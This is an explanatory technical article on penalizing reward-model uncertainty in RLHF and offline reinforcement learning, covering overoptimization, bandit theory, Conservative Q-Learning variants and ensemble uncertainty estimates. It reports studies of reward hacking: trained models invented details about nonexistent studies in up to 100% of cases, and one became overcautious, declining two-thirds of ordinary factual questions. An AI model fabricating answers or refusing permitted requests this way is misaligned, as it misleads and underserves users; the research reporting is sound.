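# What it costs to penalize answers an evaluator is unsure about

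## Why training penalizes answers the evaluator is unsure about

An uncertainty penalty lowers an answer's score, and lowers it more when the evaluator is less sure about that answer. The evaluator is usually a second neural network that predicts how good an answer is, and developers use its scores to train a language model or filter the model's outputs. Because the evaluator learned from a limited set of examples, its scores are unreliable for answers unlike them. Some bad answers of this kind score very well by accident, and the penalty keeps them from being rewarded or selected. It also lowers the scores of good answers that are unlike the examples.

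### From preferences to a policy

Most work on such penalties concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing a text. The result usually serves as the reference model, the fixed starting point for what follows.
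2. People, or another AI model, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers collect many such preferences and train a reward model to predict them.
3. An optimization algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The model under adjustment is the policy. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

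The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons. If $\hat r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2))}}$$

If a reward model scores one answer two points higher than another, it gives that answer an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. The network then returns a single number for each answer, whether it has seen ten thousand similar answers or none. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of reward model has no measure of its own uncertainty, so anyone who wants one has to add it.

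The third step maximizes this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of training prompts, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\hat r$ is an estimate of true quality, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more. $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations use this penalty as of 2026.

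The KL penalty already discourages novel answers, meaning those that the reference model rarely produces. If training raises an answer's probability from 0.1% to 10%, the penalty is $\beta \ln 100$, about $4.6\beta$, each time the policy gives that answer. Raising a common answer from 20% to 40% results in a penalty of only about $0.7\beta$ each time. The penalty does not depend on how sure the evaluator is about either answer.

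Best-of-N sampling also uses a reward model, but without training the policy. The model writes N answers, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N means harder optimization against the same reward model.

### Overoptimization

A reward model only approximates human judgment, and hard optimization against it turns up answers on which the two disagree. Measuring this with people is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as an answer's real quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and tracked the proxy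 and gold scores.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and this pattern is what overoptimization means. For best-of-N, a simple curve fitted it. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The gain in gold score was then

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ for each proxy. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and by $d = a/b$ all the gain has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this form with data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it at N = 60,000, where it held. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores.

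For the gold score to fall, and not just lag behind the proxy, the proxy's errors have to lie where optimization pushes the policy. If the errors were normally distributed, independent of quality and as variable as quality itself, half of every proxy gain would be real, and more optimization would always help a little. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case of harmless error, in which a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount and still ranks them correctly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the reward model's failures on answers outside its training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better, and the policy will move to lengths at which this is false. This is the main argument for being suspicious of answers the evaluator is unsure about.

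Overoptimization still occurs. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, by contrast, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that the gold reward leveled off instead of falling much, which they credit to the KL penalty, although 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not backed by gold reward by the end of training.

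### Pessimism and the four kinds of answer

Pessimism means choosing by a lower estimate of value instead of the best guess. As a formula:

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{pess}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, u(x,y)$$

$u(x,y)$ estimates the evaluator's uncertainty about the answer, for instance from the disagreement among several reward models, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The score is the ordinary one when $\lambda = 0$. The penalty should count epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) is an early use of this penalty in RLHF.

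*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) motivates the deduction with two answers whose estimated rewards are almost equal, where the slightly higher estimate is much the less certain. With invented numbers, let the scores be 2.1 and 2.0 and the uncertainties 0.8 and 0.1. Plain maximization takes the first answer. At $\lambda = 1$ the adjusted scores are 1.3 and 1.9, and the second wins. In general an uncertain answer $y$ loses to a rival $y'$ when

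$$\lambda\,[u(x,y)-u(x,y')] > \hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')$$

In the example any $\lambda$ above about 0.14 is enough.

The deduction can work well. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested it using best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the uncertainty deduction, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1%. However, overall accuracy can rise even when the penalty discards some correct answers, as long as it discards more wrong ones.

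Whether an answer is right appears nowhere in the inequality above, and the objection to pessimism starts from there. Answers come in four kinds, and if the evaluator is less sure about novel answers than familiar ones, the penalty treats them as follows:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (the reference model produces it often) | Small deduction; the answer keeps its rank | Small deduction; an overrated answer stays overrated |
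| Novel (the reference model produces it rarely) | Large deduction; the answer may lose to a worse one | Large deduction; this is the intended effect |

The objection is that developers intend the penalty for novel wrong answers, but it also lowers the scores of novel right ones. Yu and colleagues make a version of this objection to a different safeguard, a constraint that keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the base model's. They argue that it blocks answers that are truly better and only slightly unusual. Their own per-answer deduction is open to the same objection to some degree, since it also grows as answers become less typical.

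In one experiment, Wang and colleagues asked models about 300 things that do not exist, including studies, laws and towns. The honest reply is that the model cannot verify the item. Before reinforcement learning, their Llama model invented details in 95% of cases and their Qwen model in 83%. One of the two reward models scored invented details above honest uncertainty, and training against it raised those rates to 97% and 100%. A penalty on unfamiliar answers would probably not have helped, because the honest reply was the unfamiliar one, and it could have made that reply even rarer. Training against the other reward model increased the share of ordinary factual questions that the Qwen model left unanswered from 10% to 67%. It typically explained how to look the answer up instead. A penalty is more likely to work against this kind of error, because it was less common before training.

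### Unfamiliar to whom, and at what cost

An answer's novelty and the evaluator's uncertainty about it often do not coincide, although the table is based on the assumption that they do. Discussions of pessimism tend to conflate three separate facts.

Whether the evaluator is unsure about an answer, whether the reference model rarely produces it, and whether people find it unusual are three separate questions. The evaluator's uncertainty depends on the evaluator and the data behind it. The reference model may give the same routine answer about maritime insurance every time, even if the reward model has seen no preferences on the subject. The reference model might also solve a hard equation only once in a thousand attempts, but an exact checker can verify that solution with certainty by substituting it back in. An answer that models rarely give can also seem ordinary to readers. Wang and colleagues'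 models seldom gave replies like "I can't find any record of that study," which would surprise nobody.

Practical methods blur the difference between answers the evaluator is unsure about and answers the base model rarely writes. Yu and colleagues want to estimate where the reward model is unreliable, but they train their uncertainty estimate on answers sampled from the base model, as a substitute for the reward model's own training data. The estimate therefore partly measures what the base model tends to write. If such a penalty suppresses rare answers, that doesn't show whether the evaluator was right to be unsure about them.

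Penalizing answers the evaluator is unsure about could do three kinds of harm. The most serious is the loss of novel correct answers, where the trained policy no longer solves problems that the reference model solved once in several hundred attempts. If k is large enough, this loss lowers pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Second, correct answers may become less varied. The policy then still solves a problem but always by the same method, and pass@k may not change. Third, the style may become blander, even if every fact and method is preserved.

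Bland, uniform answers are weak evidence against a penalty, because overoptimization also causes them. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the policy without their safeguard collapsed into template-like answers late in training. Lambert lists stock phrases, hedging and repetition among the signs of overoptimization in early chat models. A developer who responds to these signs by weakening the penalty (lowering $\lambda$) may get more of them.

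The penalty does more lasting damage in training than in best-of-N. In best-of-N, it changes only which answer the system returns, and setting $\lambda$ to zero makes the discarded answers eligible again. In training, it changes the policy, so a novel correct answer that repeatedly scores below other answers becomes rarer in later samples and may eventually stop appearing.

### Offline and online learning

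Whether it makes sense to avoid uncertain answers depends heavily on whether anyone can find out more about them. In offline learning, the data are fixed, so new answers don't get labeled. In online learning, people or another trusted source can judge new answers during training, and the evaluator can learn from those judgments.

In the basic RLHF procedure, all preference labels are collected before optimization begins. The policy generates new answers throughout training, which can make the procedure look online, but without new labels those answers don't reduce the evaluator's uncertainty. Training against a frozen reward model is therefore offline in this respect.

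A fixed set of labels limits how far a policy can usefully be optimized. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyze a simplified model in which pairs are chosen for comparison without any information about their quality. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, moving further from the reference model brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises this maximum gain by only about a quarter. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, closely fit the predicted dependence on $M$.

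Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the effect of splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and training a new reward model on new feedback in each. They found that the final gold score would rise by $b\,d\log k$, where $b$ here is the constant that governs the decline in that curve. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it, but an improvement is plausible because each new reward model has data from the region that the policy has just entered.

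Online learning can reverse the sign of the uncertainty term, turning the penalty into a bonus for exploration, which means trying options of uncertain value in order to learn their value. Yu and colleagues built their penalty by reversing an exploration method called curiosity. Curiosity adds a bonus where a predictor makes large errors, and their method applies a penalty there instead. Hahami and colleagues derive both signs from the same starting objective. Averaging over the uncertain reward in a Bayesian way raises an uncertain answer's effective score, while guarding against the worst case lowers it. Guarding against the worst case has an obvious appeal when no more labels can be collected. But when labels are available, subtracting $\lambda u$ steers the policy away from the answers whose labels would most improve the evaluator, so the evaluator remains uncertain about them.

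## Deciding whether pessimism suits the data: results from offline reinforcement learning

Most of the theory behind the uncertainty penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a learner chooses a policy from a fixed record of past actions and their rewards. Researchers developed this kind of learning for fields such as medicine and driving, where trying a bad action is expensive or dangerous. A bandit problem is enough to explain much of the theory. It has several options, called arms, and each gives a random reward with an unknown mean. The record holds some number of past tries of each arm, and the learner must pick one arm without any further tries. For a language model, the arms correspond to possible answers to one prompt, and a try corresponds to one judgment of an answer.

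### Where the shortfall comes from

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one into three terms. For a bandit, let $\mu(a)$ be the true mean of arm $a$ and $q(a)$ the score by which the learner ranks it. If $\hat a$ is the arm the learner picks and $a^*$ is the best arm, then

$$\mu(a^*)-\mu(\hat a)=\underbrace{q(\hat a)-\mu(\hat a)}_{\text{spurious correlation}}+\underbrace{\mu(a^*)-q(a^*)}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}+\underbrace{q(a^*)-q(\hat a)}_{\text{optimization error}}$$

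Spurious correlation is the amount by which the chosen arm's score exceeds its true mean. If the score is the sample mean of past rewards, its error averages out to zero for any arm fixed in advance. But the learner picks the arm with the highest score, so it tends to pick arms whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose ten arms all have a true mean of 0 and the rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten sample means is 0.15 on average if every arm has 100 tries, and 1.54 if every arm has one. This is a simple model of overoptimization in which chance is the only source of error.

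Intrinsic uncertainty is the amount by which the score underrates the best arm. Optimization error is zero or negative as long as the learner picks the top-scoring arm.

Pessimism removes the spurious correlation. Let $\Gamma(a)$ be a margin wide enough that, with high probability, every sample mean lies within $\Gamma(a)$ of the true mean, for all arms at once. If the learner subtracts $\Gamma(a)$ from each sample mean, no score exceeds the true mean, and the spurious correlation is at most zero. The cost falls on the intrinsic uncertainty, because the best arm's score may now lie as much as $2\Gamma(a^*)$ below its mean. The result is

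$$\mu(a^*)-\mu(\hat a)\le 2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

Only the uncertainty about the best arm appears in this bound, so it doesn't matter how rarely the bad arms were tried. If the record contains mostly mediocre actions but a fair number of tries of the best one, a pessimistic learner can do much better than the policy that produced it.

No method can remove the intrinsic uncertainty. Suppose the record contains a single try of some arm, and consider two worlds that differ only in that arm's mean, which makes it the best arm in one and a poor arm in the other. The two worlds produce nearly the same records, so a rule that usually picks the arm will be wrong in the second world, and a rule that usually avoids it will be wrong in the first. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that for every algorithm there is some problem and dataset on which the expected shortfall is at least a constant times the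 uncertainty about the optimal policy's actions.

Together, the two bounds support the paper's claim that pessimism is optimal in the worst case, up to factors that grow with the number of features and the number of decision steps. The claim requires that rewards and transitions be linear in a known set of features, that the recorded rewards come from the same environment in which the policy will act, and that $\Gamma$ be a valid margin. The data need not cover the good actions, but if they don't, $\Gamma(a^*)$ is large and the guarantee is useless, so a method that is optimal in this sense can still miss every novel correct answer.

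### Optimism is also optimal in the worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, disputed the conclusion that theory favors pessimism. They studied rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{c}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the sample mean of arm $i$ and $n_i$ is its number of tries. A negative $c$ gives a pessimistic rule, a positive $c$ an optimistic one, and $c=0$ a neutral one that trusts the sample means. With $k$ arms, the margin that holds for all of them with probability $1-\delta$ has

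$$|c|=\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$$

They proved that, for a suitable $\delta$, every rule with $c$ between the negative and the positive of this value is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that its worst-case shortfall is about as small as any rule's can be. This is because the worst case depends on the arm with the fewest tries, and no treatment of the other arms can improve it. The result is also weak for small datasets. With four arms and means between 0 and 1, the shortfall cannot exceed 1 anyway, and their upper bound drops below 1 only when every arm has about 300 tries.

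The disagreement with Jin and colleagues is mostly about how to measure the shortfall. They measure it relative to the uncertainty about the optimal policy's actions, whereas the plain minimax criterion takes the largest shortfall over all problems with the same numbers of tries.

An example with four arms shows how differently these equally "optimal" rules behave. The true means are 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. With $k=4$ and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is $2.96/\sqrt{n}$, which is 2.96 for an arm tried once and 0.296 for an arm tried 100 times. Assume for now that the sample means equal the true means.

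Suppose the arms with means of 0.3 and 0.4 have 100 tries each and the arms with means of 0.8 and 0.9 have one each. The pessimistic scores of the 0.4 and 0.9 arms are 0.104 and −2.06, so pessimism picks the 0.4 arm. Their optimistic scores are 0.696 and 3.86, so optimism picks the 0.9 arm. If the counts are swapped so that the good arms have 100 tries each, pessimism picks the 0.9 arm and optimism picks the 0.4 arm, even though the means are the same.

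Xiao and colleagues also asked which rule wins if chance decides which arms have many tries. They compared their upper bounds on the shortfall, letting $m$ of the $k$ arms have unlimited tries and the rest one try each. The pessimistic rule has the lower bound with probability at least

$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

For two well-tried arms out of four, this is 5/6. Comparing upper bounds does not settle which rule performs better, so they also ran simulations. With two arms, pessimism and optimism were each best on half of the problems. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems where pessimism beat both alternatives quickly approached 1.

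Pessimism has this advantage because of noise. The table lists all six possible pairs of well-tried arms in the example. The middle columns are for the case where sample means equal true means, and the last two give the average true mean of the chosen arm when each reward has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Arms with 100 tries | Pessimism picks, no noise | Optimism picks, no noise | Pessimism's average, with noise | Optimism's average, with noise |
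|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

Each rule wins three times without noise, but pessimism wins five times out of six when noise is added. This is because optimism chooses between two arms based on one noisy try of each, and often gets the worse one. Pessimism gives up a little in the rows where the well-tried arms include 0.8 but not 0.9. It loses badly only in the last row, where the record contains nothing good. For a language model, that row corresponds to a prompt where every familiar answer is mediocre and all the correct ones are novel.

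### No rule is best on every problem

Xiao and colleagues proved that, in the offline setting, no single rule can come within a constant factor of the best rule for each problem on every problem. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems with two arms each, where the better arm in one is the worse arm in the other. A rule that leans toward the first arm does very well on one problem and worse on the other. On at least one of the two problems, any rule's shortfall is many times that of a rule that leans toward the better arm, and this ratio grows without limit as the data grow.

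But the ratio can mislead. With 100 tries of the less-tried arm, a rule that picks the higher sample mean errs less than once in a million times on these problems. The leaning rule errs far less often, so the ratio is enormous, but no developer would notice the difference. The theorem rules out one definition of the best method, though it doesn't show that the choice of method usually matters much.

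Xiao and colleagues proposed a weighted criterion to distinguish the rules. It divides a rule's shortfall on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's mean when the best arm is already known. Pessimism is nearly optimal under this criterion. Its worst ratio grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of tries, while for some sequences of datasets the ratios of the optimistic and neutral rules exceed that rate by an unbounded factor.

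This is a reasonable defense of pessimism, but it discounts the failure that matters here. When the best arm has few tries, its mean is hard to estimate, so the criterion divides the loss by a large number and even a large loss counts for little. Someone who worries about novel correct answers would want those losses to count in full.

### How much of the data has to be good

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes the data with a single number, $C^*$. For a bandit, $C^*$ is one divided by the best action's share of the data. It is 1 if every recorded action is the best one, as in data from a perfect expert, and 10 if the best action makes up 10% of the data.

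With $N$ tries in total, the shortfall of a pessimistic rule is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, ignoring logarithms. This agrees with the bound of Jin and colleagues, because $N/C^*$ is the number of tries of the best arm. When $C^*\ge 2$, meaning the best arm accounts for at most half of the record, no rule can improve on that rate in the worst case.

A neutral rule can fail even on excellent data. Suppose the best arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other arms give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If there are many other arms with one try each, some of them will have given 1, and the neutral rule ranks those above the best arm. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset of at least 500 tries, there are problems on which this rule loses almost 0.3 in expected reward, although more than 90% of the tries are of the best arm.

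When the best arm makes up more than half of the record, ignoring the rewards and picking the arm with the most tries works better than pessimism. With 100 tries, two-thirds of them of the best arm, the bound on this imitation rule's shortfall is about 0.003, while $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ is 0.12. But imitation can fail completely if the best arm's share is below half.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also point out that the pessimistic rule is the same as the neutral rule when the penalty has zero strength, and becomes imitation as the strength goes to infinity, because the number of times each arm was tried comes to outweigh its rewards. They show that no single way of setting the strength is optimal both for records dominated by the best arm and for mixed ones. A developer who keeps raising $\lambda$ therefore gradually moves from following the evaluator's judgment to imitating whatever produced the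 data.

With several contexts, which correspond to prompts, the picture is more favorable. For $S$ contexts, the pessimistic rule has a shortfall of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N}$$

and this is the best possible rate for every $C^*$, again ignoring logarithms. On pure expert data only the $S/N$ term remains, so a hundred times as much data cuts the shortfall by a factor of 100. On mixed data the square root dominates and the factor is 10.

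### Conservative Q-Learning

The margins above require counting how often each action was tried, which is of little use when actions vary continuously, as a robot's do. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used alternative, CQL. CQL trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The usual training target is the immediate reward plus the network's own prediction for the next state, computed with an action that the current policy would choose there. If the data contain no such action, nothing corrects the prediction. The policy then moves toward actions with overestimated values, those values enter later targets, and the error spreads.

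CQL adds a penalty to the usual squared error, which Kumar and colleagues build up in steps:

1. They add $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}[Q(s,a)]$ to the loss, where $\nu$ is some distribution over actions and $\alpha$ is the level of conservatism. Minimizing the loss now pushes down the predicted values of actions that $\nu$ favors. With a large enough $\alpha$, every prediction is a lower bound on the true value.
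2. They subtract $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}[Q(s,a)]$, where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the policy that produced the data. This pushes the values of recorded actions back up. Individual predictions may now be too high, but if $\nu$ is the learned policy, its average predicted value is still a lower bound for suitable $\alpha$.
3. They let $\nu$ concentrate on the actions that currently have the highest predicted values, while a further term keeps it spread out. In the common version, the penalty becomes

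$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}[Q(s,a)]\Big]$$

The first part of this expression is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when some action's predicted value is much higher than those of the recorded actions.

If the network could adjust each value separately, step 2 would lower an action's value in each update by

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\nu(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

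The penalty is $9\alpha$ for an action that $\nu$ takes half of the time and the data contain 5% of the time, and zero for an action equally common in both. It penalizes unfamiliarity and doesn't depend on measured uncertainty. If the dataset grows a hundredfold with the same proportions, the evidence about a rare action improves, but the penalty stays the same unless someone lowers $\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues note that the $\alpha$ needed for the lower bound shrinks as data accumulate.

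### Evidence that the penalty is often too strong

Most successors to CQL respond to the criticism that it is too conservative. They are tested on D4RL, a benchmark that includes simulated walking and running robots. Its datasets range from random actions to expert behavior, with the behavior of a half-trained ("medium") policy in between. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to the expert.

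In *ACL-QL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran CQL on HalfCheetah, a running robot, at several levels of conservatism. When they compared levels 1, 10 and 20 on expert, medium and random data, level 20 did better on expert data and worse on random data. They give scores for a closely related set of datasets, in which "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert behavior and "medium-replay" contains everything the medium policy did while it was learning. The last column shows their own method, which learns a separate level for each action and suppresses an action less if it seems good.

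| HalfCheetah data | CQL, level 1 | Level 5 | Level 10 | Level 20 | ACL-QL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 54.9 | 78.2 | 67.5 | 85.3 | 87.4 |
| Medium | 56.2 | 47.5 | 47.1 | 45.8 | 69.8 |
| Medium-replay | 14.1 | 46.4 | 46.7 | 43.6 | 55.9 |
| Random | 28.8 | 26.1 | 21.8 | 6.8 | 28.5 |

The top and bottom rows fit the theory. Staying close to the data helps when they contain expert behavior but not when they contain only random behavior. But the medium-replay row is evidence against the simple rule that poor data call for a weak penalty, because those data are far from expert and the weakest penalty was by far the worst choice. The medium-expert scores don't rise steadily either.

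Wu and colleagues also report that, on the medium data, a method without conservatism predicted an average value of 1,569, CQL at level 10 predicted 273, and ACL-QL predicted 694. The same base method predicted 826 when it could try actions and correct its errors. This figure is an imperfect reference because it comes from a different policy, but it suggests that the unpenalized values were about twice what they should have been and CQL's were about a third.

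*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tries to make the penalty more selective. It lets an unrecorded action have a high value as long as that value stays below the value of the best action the data support. In practice, the method samples ten actions from a model of the data, takes the highest predicted value among them, and trains the values of unrecorded actions toward it. The method averaged 79.2 over 15 datasets, against 67.3 for CQL. On the three random datasets it scored 28.5, 31.8 and 17.0, against 17.5, 7.9 and 5.1 for CQL, but CQL was level or slightly ahead on two of the three expert datasets.

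Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to better generalization, since the network no longer has to learn a sharp drop in value at the edge of the data. The policy probably didn't improve by choosing good novel actions. In the exact version of the method, an unrecorded action always ranks just below the best recorded one, so the policy never picks it, however good it is. A milder penalty can therefore raise average scores without making novel correct answers any more likely to be chosen.

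*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Levine and colleagues, 2024) goes further and lowers values only for actions far from the recorded ones, because neural networks tend to interpolate well and extrapolate badly. It passes each action through a network trained to reproduce recorded actions, and counts the action as far away if the reproduction error exceeds the average error on the data. The method averaged 80.3 on the same 15 tasks, against 70.4 for CQL. On maze tasks, where the robot has to combine pieces of recorded routes, it averaged 79.2, against 50.6 for CQL.

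These comparisons are less reliable than the averages make them look. Shimizu and colleagues could not reproduce the published scores of Lyu and colleagues' method. When they reran its official code, it averaged 70.0, slightly below CQL. CQL's score on random HalfCheetah data is 17.5 in one paper and 31.1 in the other. Shimizu and colleagues also tuned the penalty for each dataset, with strengths from 0.05 to 15. For two of the three robots, the tuned penalty was stronger for expert data than for random data. For the third, it was 1 for expert data and 15 for random data, but the method scored under 5 on that random dataset, so that setting may not mean much.

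None of this supports dropping the penalty. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the base method without a penalty averaged 9.0, even though it had the best score on random HalfCheetah data. When Shimizu and colleagues removed their penalty, the score on medium-expert HalfCheetah data fell from 98.8 to 13.4. Too strong a penalty also hurt performance. On medium data, the score was 68.3 at the best strength and 46.5 at the highest one tested, about the same as with no penalty.

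### Do the data already contain good answers?

A practitioner deciding how pessimistic to be should check whether the evaluator's training data already contain good answers. Those data matter because they determine where the evaluator's scores are reliable. The check should cover each kind of prompt separately. A dataset with excellent answers to easy questions and none to hard ones looks fine on average, but the penalty will make answers to the hard ones worse.

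If most recorded answers are good, a strong penalty does little harm, and plain imitation may do as well. Pessimism helps most when good answers are present but in the minority, because the evaluator can identify them and the penalty keeps barely tested answers from scoring above them. The relevant sample size is then the number of good answers, which is 1,000 in a dataset of 50,000 judged answers if 2% are good.

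If the data contain no good answers, pessimism will reliably return the best of the mediocre ones. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for uncertainty does not fix this offline. Optimism won in the four-arm example because the data already covered both bad arms, so only good arms were left to gamble on, but no dataset covers nearly all the bad answers to a prompt. Optimism makes sense when new feedback can correct its mistakes. Without new feedback, the realistic choice is how much pessimism to use.

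### What does not carry over to language models

The robot benchmarks probably exaggerate the harm of having no penalty for RLHF. Much of the collapse in those benchmarks happens because a network trains repeatedly on its own predictions. In the RLHF procedure described earlier, the reward model scores a complete answer once, so its errors do not compound this way. The KL penalty also already keeps the policy near the reference model, and it has its own coverage bounds.

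A reward model's errors can also be systematic. Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards are unbiased samples of the true reward. If human judges consistently prefer longer answers, more of their labels will shrink the estimated uncertainty but leave the bias in place. Pessimism removes errors caused by chance in a small sample, so it doesn't correct a bias that all the labels share.

Counting how often each answer has been tried does not work for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word pieces a model writes), there are $10^{2500}$ possible answers of 500 tokens. If each is an arm, the margin in Xiao and colleagues' formula becomes about $107/\sqrt{n}$ at $\delta=0.05$. Bringing it below 1 for a single answer would take about 11,500 judgments of that answer, and almost every answer has none. Similarly, if most prompts in a dataset appear only once, $S/N$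 is close to 1, and the bound for several contexts gives no guarantee.

Anything useful therefore depends on generalization between answers, and the linear case that Jin and colleagues analyze shows how this can work. Each prompt and answer has a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, and the uncertainty is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(x,y)},\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_{i}\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\phi(x_i,y_i)^\top$$

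where the sum runs over the data. If 99 recorded answers have the same feature vector of length 1 as a new answer, the expression equals 0.1, even if nobody has ever written the new answer before. If the new answer's vector is at right angles to all the recorded ones, it equals 1. An answer can thus be novel in its wording while the evaluator is fairly sure about it.

This helps only if the features capture what makes an answer right. Jin and colleagues assume the features are known, but a reward model has to learn them. Suppose its features capture the topic and layout of a mathematical proof but not whether each step follows. The penalty is then small for a wrong proof in conventional form and large for a correct proof in unusual notation.

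## Choosing a measure of the evaluator's uncertainty

The penalty subtracts $\lambda\,u(x,y)$ from an answer's score, but nobody can observe $u(x,y)$ directly. Estimators instead measure something that tends to accompany uncertainty, such as disagreement among several reward models, a shortage of similar comparisons in the data, a wide spread of ratings, or distance from typical text. Two estimators can disagree about which of two answers is more uncertain, so the choice of estimator affects which correct answers risk a large penalty.

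### Disagreement among reward models

The most common estimator is an ensemble. Developers train $K$ reward models on the same preferences from different random starting points, and each model scores the answer. The mean serves as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat r_k(x,y),\qquad u(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat r_k(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

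The models should agree on how good an answer is when the data are enough to determine it, and random differences between the models should show up in their scores when the data are not. Some methods use the variance, $u^2$, instead of the standard deviation, $u$, so a $\lambda$ tuned for one doesn't suit the other.

Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each model can add its own constant to all of its scores for that prompt without changing any prediction. Differences between these constants then count as disagreement between the models, which can distort the uncertainty estimate. Suppose the real disagreement about two answers is 0.1 and 0.8, and the constants vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The measured values become 1.00 and 1.28, and the gap between the answers shrinks from 0.7 to 0.28. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein,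 Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding a small training term that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

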